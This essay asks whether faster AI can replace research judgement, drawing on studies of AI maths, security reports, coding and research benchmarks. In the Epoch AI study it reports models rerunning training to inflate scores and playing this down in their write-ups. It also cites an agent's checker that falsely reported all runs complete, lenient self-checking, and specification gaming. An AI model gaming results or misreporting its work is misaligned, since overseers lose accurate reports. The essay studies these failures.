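The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Suppose such a map never flattens or folds the space around any point, which mathematicians test by checking that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The conjecture was that the map then never sends two points to the same place, and that another map of the same kind can undo it.

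In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, in a post that Monash Lens quotes in the title of *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is always −2, so if the conjecture were true, no two points would map to the same point. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle, and others checked it in the proof language Lean on the day of the announcement. The conjecture is now known to be false in three or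 more dimensions and is still open in two.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog *What's new*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why guessing is unlikely to have found the counterexample, even though it is easy to check. For a map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must all be zero, while each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even if each of these 360 coefficients had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3³⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁷², maps to try. A machine running a million times faster could still try only a negligible fraction of them.

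The map's structure makes it much less of a coincidence. Tao derives it from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so multiplication sends three different pairs to the same product. But if the two factors share no root, a small change to the product leaves no doubt about which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore reversible near every such pair but not as a whole. The remaining difficulty is cutting the map down to three dimensions while keeping everything polynomial, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why this is possible.

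Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, so it does not show how Fable found the map. But the model must have narrowed the possibilities enormously, whether by reasoning about structure or by searching a well-chosen family of maps, and choosing where to look is a large part of judgement. A person also contributed some of that judgement. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, in the announcement with prompting the question. The quick check also helped, because failed attempts took little time to rule out, and one success does not show how many failures came before it.

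Two other results of 2026 took more than a short calculation to check. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means, roughly, that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain formulas that are easy to write down. A proof has to rule out every possible method, so a single example is not enough. Both companies also released versions of their proofs for Lean, software that checks each step.

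Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't show which lemma to try next, and guessing rarely succeeds when a proof takes many steps. These results support the claim that AI systems have acquired mathematical judgement more than the claim that speed can replace it. They are also a poor test of the fast moron argument, which is about machines whose judgement is worse than a human researcher's.

### Security reports to curl

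curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, and a small team of maintainers reads every report of a security flaw in it. During 2025 and early 2026, people sent them a growing number of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Writing one took the sender almost no effort, while refuting it took an expert's time, so the maintainers closed their programme of rewards for reports on 1 February 2026. This is perhaps the clearest real example of a fast moron. The machine produced plausible claims much faster than the people who had to judge them could work.

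Skilled researchers, however, had been using specialised AI tools to find genuine faults in curl since the summer of 2025. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a conference talk in which Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, discussed both the worthless reports and real flaws that other tools had missed.

In the spring of 2026, reports arrived about twice as often as in 2025, but the share describing confirmed vulnerabilities recovered to 15 or 16 percent, matching the rate in 2024, before the flood of worthless reports. Many of the rest described real bugs that were not security problems. Stenberg wrote in a post quoted in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that the worthless reports are "gone", and he attributed the change mainly to better tools.

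A speed-up alone would have produced more reports without raising the share that were right, so this looks like an improvement in quality. The end of the rewards complicates the comparison, since it probably discouraged people who only wanted the money. But the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used software projects, described the same trend, which curl's rules cannot explain. Some of the improvement may also come from added checking instead of better judgement. AI-written reports now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, and a tool that has to produce one will discard many false alarms before anyone sees them.

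The tools are still poor at judging whether a bug is a security problem, which no demonstration can settle. In May, a scan of curl's code with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and rejected three because the documentation already described the behaviour. Stenberg (2026) reports similar results for a batch of 45 AI findings. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the facts backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

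Correct reports can overwhelm people too. By mid-2026 curl was receiving more than one vulnerability report a day. At a confirmation rate of 15 percent, that is four or five new vulnerabilities a month, each of which needs a patch and a public explanation, and about 25 other reports that someone has to read. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so they could rest (Stenberg, 2026). The version of curl planned for 14 October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first since 2023 that the project rated as high severity. Better AI output made curl safer, but the rate of improvement still depended on how much work the maintainers could handle.

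### More code, but how much more software?

Two studies have measured what happens when programmers produce code faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it adds the change to the product.

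Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They cautiously estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The multiplier could be as high as 2.09 if AI also caused the rise that all developers shared. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise the count by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

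The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The number of reversals per developer went up by about 40 percent, but the number of changes went up by more. This roughly fits the first two premises of the fast moron argument, which imply more work of about the same standard. The extra work was useful here because the standard was already high enough.

However, the checks became weaker over the same period. The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically by AI grew from about 19 to 84 percent. A steady rate of reversals could mean that the code was as good as before, or that people were noticing fewer of its faults. As He and colleagues point out, the reversal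 rate also excludes faults that take a long time to appear and code that is merely hard to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase reached 140 percent with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180 percent with agents that work on their own. But releases, the finished versions offered to users, rose by only 30 percent. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

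They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, which is low. An illustration with equal weights, which are invented, shows how much this limits the value of speed. If A is the amount of AI work and H the amount of human work, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

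If A and H both start at 1, raising A by 180 percent, to 2.8, raises output by 24 percent. Raising A to 1,000 raises output by only 26 percent, because human work is then almost the only limit. Doubling both A and H would double output.

The two studies are compatible, because they measure different stages of the work. A company can merge twice as many changes without releasing twice as many products, and people do not spend more time using apps just because there are more of them. The settings also differ, since He and colleagues studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its spending on it.

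In both studies, people decided what to build, which suggestions to accept and usually what to release, so the results measure people and AI working together, not the AI's judgement alone. There are at least two possible reasons why releases rose only slightly. The extra code may have been good, but people could not test and ship it fast enough, in which case better automated checking would let them ship a large backlog of useful work. Or much of the code may not have been worth shipping, in which case faster checking would mostly reject it sooner. To tell these apart, researchers would have to let AI systems choose which changes to make and compare their value with that of changes chosen by experienced developers.

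## How well can AI systems judge research ideas?

Testing a system's research taste requires letting it make a researcher's choices and seeing how they turn out. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn faster from cleaner data. They have to decide whether the question is worth weeks of work, which experiment would answer it, whether a small gain is real, and when to give up if the gains never come. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) calls the choice of question strategic taste, and the design of experiments and reading of results tactical taste. Knowing when to stop requires both, because the researcher has to read a run of bad results correctly and then find something better to work on. A system may be good at some of these decisions and bad at others, and most studies test only one or two.

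### Problems that come with a score

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) was an early comparison of AI agents and human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, each scored automatically. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

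The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them an early lead, but the experts overtook them by getting more out of each additional hour. This looked a lot like the fast moron argument in practice.

Agents have since become much better at this kind of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for example by training a small language model faster. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best of three models at speeding up the training of an image classifier, and also exploited gaps in the rules. But an agent that both picks the changes and writes the code can do well by coding quickly and accurately, even if its choices are mediocre.

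### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two skills. The system under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The researchers keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. In an example task that they published but did not use in the test, the aim is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts text well in all nine.

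Each attempt had a limit of five days and 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip made for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, then did the task under the same limits, with the same coding agent and without AI advice. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt at it was the standard for comparison.

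The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computing the best expert needs as a model does to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needs about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

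This is a good test of the fast moron argument because thinking faster doesn't make the chip run experiments any faster. A system that picks poor experiments uses up its 40 hours however fast it thinks. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, meaning the best experts needed less than three hours of computing to match what it achieved in 40. Models of that generation often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution. "Fast moron" describes o1 quite well here, but not Opus 5.5.

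The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The quality of their final results, ignoring the computing used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So the recent gains have come mostly from reaching good results sooner. Models have also become better at using long computing times, which was the agents' weakness in RE-Bench. Only 21 percent of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's.

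TasteVal also gives some evidence on how well models interpret results, and here the experts still had an advantage. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. People usually made one change at a time, but Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

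A related skill is predicting how an experiment will turn out, since a researcher who already knows the answer can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between the simple guess and that limit.

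The tasks were easier than most research because a quick, reliable score showed whether each change had helped. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions in which the model could not see the score or how it was calculated. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, since the experts had done the original versions with the score. Still, we would expect a drop of about half if part of the models' apparent judgement came from the score.

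### Choosing between ideas

In TasteVal, people had already decided which problems were worth solving. Testing how well a system chooses a question is harder, because the value of the answer may take months or years to become clear. The usual shortcut is to ask experts to judge a proposal, and a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang shows how misleading that can be.

In earlier work, expert reviewers had rated research ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by experts. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas of both kinds. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas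 scored higher on many measures.

The model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. It is more useful as evidence about the reviewers. If experienced researchers can't tell from a proposal which ideas will hold up, a model that agrees with them perfectly may still be a poor judge of ideas.

Some tests compare a model's judgment of papers with how often those papers were later cited. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an account of the TastyBench project, describes asking models to rank papers by how quickly they would collect citations. The team concluded that the models of the time were not superhuman at this. But citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the researchers are, so they are a rough guide to whether a question was worth asking.

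*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The models had to pick the better proposal in each pair, as judged by experienced researchers. To make those judgements more reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the answer key only 77 percent of the time. Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length and 48 percent when it reasoned briefly, which is no better than chance.

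With 92 pairs, chance could easily move a score by five percentage points, so 60 percent is weak evidence of any skill. Having the model vote many times on each pair would not help where it consistently picks the worse proposal.

In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. Tests for the first kind are easier to build, because a clear measurement can replace human opinion. AI companies can also train models on such measurements, so this kind of taste may well improve faster.

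### Whole projects

Other studies have given agents a research question and left them to do everything else. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which produced a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The bar was fairly low, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. Two other papers by the system did not pass, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Peer review is also inconsistent. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they found that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

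*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. It measured their methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

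On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15 percent after correcting for the method's slower training. Sol seems to have achieved this improvement by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had obtained. They reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

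Suppose a method is useless, and its score varies from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method really is, the best of a hundred about 2.5 points, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. A faster system does more runs, which will make its false improvements larger if it reports the best run but bring it closer to the truth if it reports the average.

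OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did better on Epoch's task, but it had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and based its method on it. Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper too, and it started to rebuild SDPO. The method works, but Fable 5.1 misread several bad early results and gave up too soon, so choosing the right idea was evidently not enough.

Kirgis and colleagues found agents making the opposite mistake of persisting with a poor approach. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and a separate budget for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as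 they would submissions to a top conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and reviewed a large literature. The reviewers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Things went wrong after that. Kirgis and colleagues report that one agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small artificial datasets and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work.

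AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The reviews are therefore weak evidence that the system had good judgement and failed to use it.

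Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures, except that Sol used up its $3,000 in about two days. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, which the agents could see from the start. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of whether the work was honest and traceable.

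This result sounds worse than it is, because a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and met 84 percent of the conditions for the research. It was also the judge, which may have helped it. No human scientists attempted the same follow-ups, so nobody knows how many of their papers would have passed.

The records of how the agents worked are more informative than the pass rate. Lee and colleagues read 64 of them and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one project, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments at two sizes but left four of them out of the launch program. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and rerunning it at any speed would have given the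 same result.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different parts of research taste and judged success in different ways.

| Study | What the AI had to judge | What decided success | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Which changes to try | Automatic score | Ahead of experts at 2 hours, behind at 32 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Which experiments to run and what they showed | Automatic score | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
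| Baig and colleagues | Which proposal was better | Researchers' preferences | 60%, against 77% for people |
| Owen and Bye | What method to invent, how to test it and when to stop | Measured gain, checked by people | 15% of a published method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Which approach to take, how to test it and when to stop | Review by experts on the question | Both papers rejected |
| Lee and colleagues | How to carry out a given idea and when it was finished | A scientist's conditions | None of 135 papers met them all |

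The results from TasteVal and Epoch AI are the hardest to reconcile, since both tasks involved improving a measurable result. One difference is that Epoch's task required a new method as good as SDPO, while TasteVal did not require anyone to invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' TasteVal submissions, and it found no component that was missing from the published literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72 percent of them combined known methods.

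*An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) makes a similar distinction between shallow and deep improvements. Its example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One deep improvement was Muon, a training method that people developed in 2024, which cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. An AI system has improved a different piece of code, part of a program for predicting protein structures, by more than 15 percent over the best human version. Expert engineers described its strategy as similar to that of the best humans "but executed better".

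The human standards also differed. TasteVal's experts had the same task and the same computing as the models. Epoch's comparison was with SDPO, a method that succeeded well enough to be written up in a paper, and it left out the many ideas that failed in the same period. An ordinary team of experts given 3,000 hours of GPU time might well find nothing as good. The 15 percent result shows that these models could not invent a strong method on demand, but not that a typical researcher could.

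Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, has a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, which means it is slightly less efficient than the best experts even with a clear score to guide it. Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient. But newer models have not solved the whole problem, since Opus 5.5 passed the honesty check on only four of its 15 papers for Lee and colleagues.

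OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in everyday work at the company in October 2026, agents completed without help 46 percent of the tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) emphasises the failures on this code in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Monitoring a training run requires deciding whether the results look right, and the agents did that much better than they wrote one difficult kind of code, so AI is not simply good at engineering and bad at judgement.

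But these rates don't measure how well AI systems choose research questions. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over and presumably avoided ones they expected the agents to fail. People supplied the problem in all of these studies except TASTE, where models only chose between existing proposals. Hardly anyone has tested whether an AI would choose well if it set its own research programme for a year.

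The best systems match or beat strong human researchers at choosing experiments when they have a reliable score to work towards, so "poor judgement" is no longer a fair description of them in that setting. It is still fair when they have to decide whether their own results are sound or whether to abandon an approach. The little evidence on choosing research questions puts them below experts, although experts have not been impressive at judging untested ideas either.

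Extra speed may help with some of these weaknesses and not others. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. The model began writing down predictions before seeing the results and setting conditions for cancelling an experiment. A faster model could do much more of this in the same time. But the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main study finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused. They already had time to reconsider and did not use it, so making them faster would only have left more time unused.

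## Can learning to learn turn speed into better judgement?

The fast moron argument depends on an AI's judgement being fixed. That was roughly true of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, because the models inside them did not change during the six days of work. But a system that learns from its own attempts gets a hundred times as much practice in a month if it runs a hundred times faster, and if practice improves its judgement, then so does speed. This is the strongest reply to the argument, because it is consistent with speed and judgement being different things and requires only that speed can produce judgement.

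The usual way for a machine to learn from its own output is a loop:

1. The system makes many attempts at a set of problems.
2. A verifier checks the attempts.
3. Training changes the system so that it makes more attempts like the ones that passed.
4. The changed system tries again, preferably on harder problems.

Training the system on the verifier's results means it needs fewer attempts next time. Without that training, the process would be generate-and-test, and the system would be no better at the end than at the start.

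### How a poor judge might teach itself

In the invented example that introduced the argument, 5 percent of a machine's ideas were correct, and it accepted 60 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose it trains on the ideas it accepts, and the training works perfectly, so that its new ideas are correct as often as the accepted ones were. A correct idea is three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so one round of training triples the odds that an idea is correct. The effect of later rounds depends on the machine's mistakes in checking.

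| Rounds of training | Share of ideas correct, if checking mistakes are random | Share of ideas correct, if the same mistakes recur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 14% |

If the mistakes are random, a wrong idea that slips through one round will probably fail in a later one, and the odds of being right triple each round. After five rounds, a machine with poor judgement has taught itself to be right 93 percent of the time. If each round takes a month at normal speed, the whole process takes five months, or a day and a half at a hundred times that speed. The fast moron argument would be wrong about such a machine.

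The last column assumes that the machine accepts the same fifth of wrong ideas every time. After one round it produces only the kinds of ideas it accepts, so checking them again adds no information. It has also stopped producing the 40 percent of correct ideas that it rejects. With extra speed it reaches 14 percent sooner but does not go higher. Because copies of a language model tend to share mistakes, a model working alone should be closer to the last column.

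### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of a machine turning speed into judgement. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. Given a position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program plays against itself, using the network to guide a search through possible continuations before each move. The move it picks after searching is usually better than the network's first suggestion. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves picked after searching and its estimates are closer to the actual results, which improves the next search. Starting from random play, AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in less than a day, after playing far more games than a person could in a lifetime.

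Estimating who is winning is a form of judgement, and AlphaZero learned to do this entirely through fast practice. It started out playing worse than a human beginner. So speed can take a system from far below human ability to far above it, at least in chess.

Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules fit into a short program, so AlphaZero could play real games entirely inside the computer, without waiting for anything outside it. The rules also determine who won, so it never trained on a wrong result. Because its opponent was always as strong as it was, the games became harder as it improved. In research, results arrive slowly and are easy to misread, and answering one question doesn't automatically produce a slightly harder one.

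### When a language model marks its own work

Developers now train language models in a similar loop, with known maths answers or software tests as the verifier. Many tasks have no such verifier, so a model would have to learn from its own ratings of its answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions, rate their own answers and keep the ones they rated well. The generation-verification gap is the difference in accuracy between the kept answers and all the answers. In the invented example it starts at about 9 percentage points (14 minus 5). One round of training can raise accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the training fails to capture, so a model with no gap learns nothing from its own ratings.

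On maths questions, the smallest models had almost no gap, or even a negative one, although they got some answers right. For larger models, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the amount of computing used to train them. On trivia questions, no model gained even one percentage point, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognise the right answer.

On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, even though checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B solved 9 percent of the puzzles, but about 26 percent of the answers it kept after checking were right. The answers the smaller Qwen-2 models kept were about as accurate as their answers overall.

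When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school maths, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smallest model's answers also became less varied. With each round it did better with a few attempts per question but worse with many, perhaps because it kept discarding rare right answers that it failed to identify as correct. This is close to the last column of the table.

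Much newer models can also level off early. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* describes a 2026 experiment with DeepSeek V4 Flash on a question-answering task. Performance rose for the first few rounds and then stopped improving, though the program ran to round 40.

Without an outside check, a model may not detect that it has stopped improving. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions and decide what counted as an improvement. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped after one to three rounds, on the grounds that it had no evidence of a problem to fix. GPT-4o almost never stopped. In one run it went through 101 rounds, adding material such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks", and running it faster would have produced longer instructions in the same time.

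Training on unchecked output can do more lasting harm. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's flawed reflections can strengthen its wrong beliefs. It treats model collapse, the degradation of a model repeatedly trained on its own output, as a separate danger that would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge.

The main reply is that these loops stall for lack of new information, and a system can look for more. Song and colleagues found that combining different ways of checking usually widened the gap. For Qwen-2 1.5B, two methods that gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points separately gave 7.7 together. Using a stronger model as the checker also widened the gap, but using one to produce the answers narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. So a system that gets better at solving problems also has to get better at checking, or the loop will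 slow down.

A model may also learn more from several copies of itself than from one. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) reports useful gains from training a model on what a group of its copies achieved together. The paper warns that a model acting as worker, improver and judge at once may reinforce its own errors.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

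A good verifier doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training against a verifier mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass a check. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

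Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The untrained models also overtook the trained ones on programming tasks, where guessing is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities, but the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from.

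Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the loop still turns speed into quality, since a model that succeeds on the first attempt instead of the seventieth has clearly improved. But their result would limit this improvement, because training could only bring out solutions that the untrained model would sometimes have found. Speed would then make a system more dependable without making it capable of anything new.

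*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its starting abilities. Practice on easier problems might do this by making success on harder ones frequent enough to learn from. If a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, ten thousand attempts have only about a 1 percent chance of producing a success. If easier problems first raise its success rate to one in a thousand, the same ten thousand attempts will produce about ten. Speed also helps directly, because a machine a hundred times as fast could make a million attempts at the original problem in the same time.

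Some systems now produce their own sequence of problems. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Play SWE-RL, in which one model alternately plants bugs in real software and repairs them. The bugs become more complex as training goes on. This is about as close as programming comes to AlphaZero's games against itself.

The dispute is still open. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models with the training methods of early 2025. They suggested that longer training, better exploration and more interaction with an environment might add new abilities. AlphaZero did learn strategies that its random starting network would never have produced in practice.

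### Improving the learning rule

AlphaZero became better at chess but not at learning. Its designers wrote the rule that turned games into changes to the network, and that rule did not change during training. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Ordinary learning changes what a system does. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, also changes the system's inductive bias, the assumptions that make some things easier for it to learn than others. Recursive self-improvement also changes the procedure that revises those assumptions.

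As a made-up example, suppose a system needs 1,000 attempts to learn a skill, so ten skills take 10,000. If each skill it learns cuts the attempts needed for the next by 20 percent, ten skills take about 4,500, and the total never exceeds 5,000, however many skills it learns. In practice the reductions would have to stop at some point. But they multiply the benefit of speed, because a faster system makes more attempts per day and each attempt teaches it more.

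Hall gives a reason to doubt that such savings can continue. A learner that makes strong assumptions learns quickly, but only where those assumptions hold. Weaker assumptions would let it learn anything in principle, but too slowly to be useful. If this is right, no practical learner can be fully general. Hall's answer is again the scientific community, which can replace assumptions that fail.

The main historical evidence against such a learner comes from early attempts to build one. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that explored mathematics by altering concepts and following up the ones its rules of thumb rated as interesting. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. Its successor, Eurisko, could also alter the rules of thumb. By Hall's account, these two programs came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but both eventually stopped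 making progress. After decades of similar disappointments, some researchers began to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

Lenat and John Seely Brown later traced AM's early success partly to Lisp, the language it was written in. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often happened to define another sensible concept. As the programs grew longer, a small change was much more likely to produce nonsense. A faster computer would have helped only a little, because the share of useful changes kept falling.

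Hall replies that evolution faced the same problem and should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so some method must exist for keeping the search manageable as complexity grows. Language models may provide one, because a model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that are likely to make sense. This removes much of the difficulty that stopped AM, although the model's knowledge then sets a limit.

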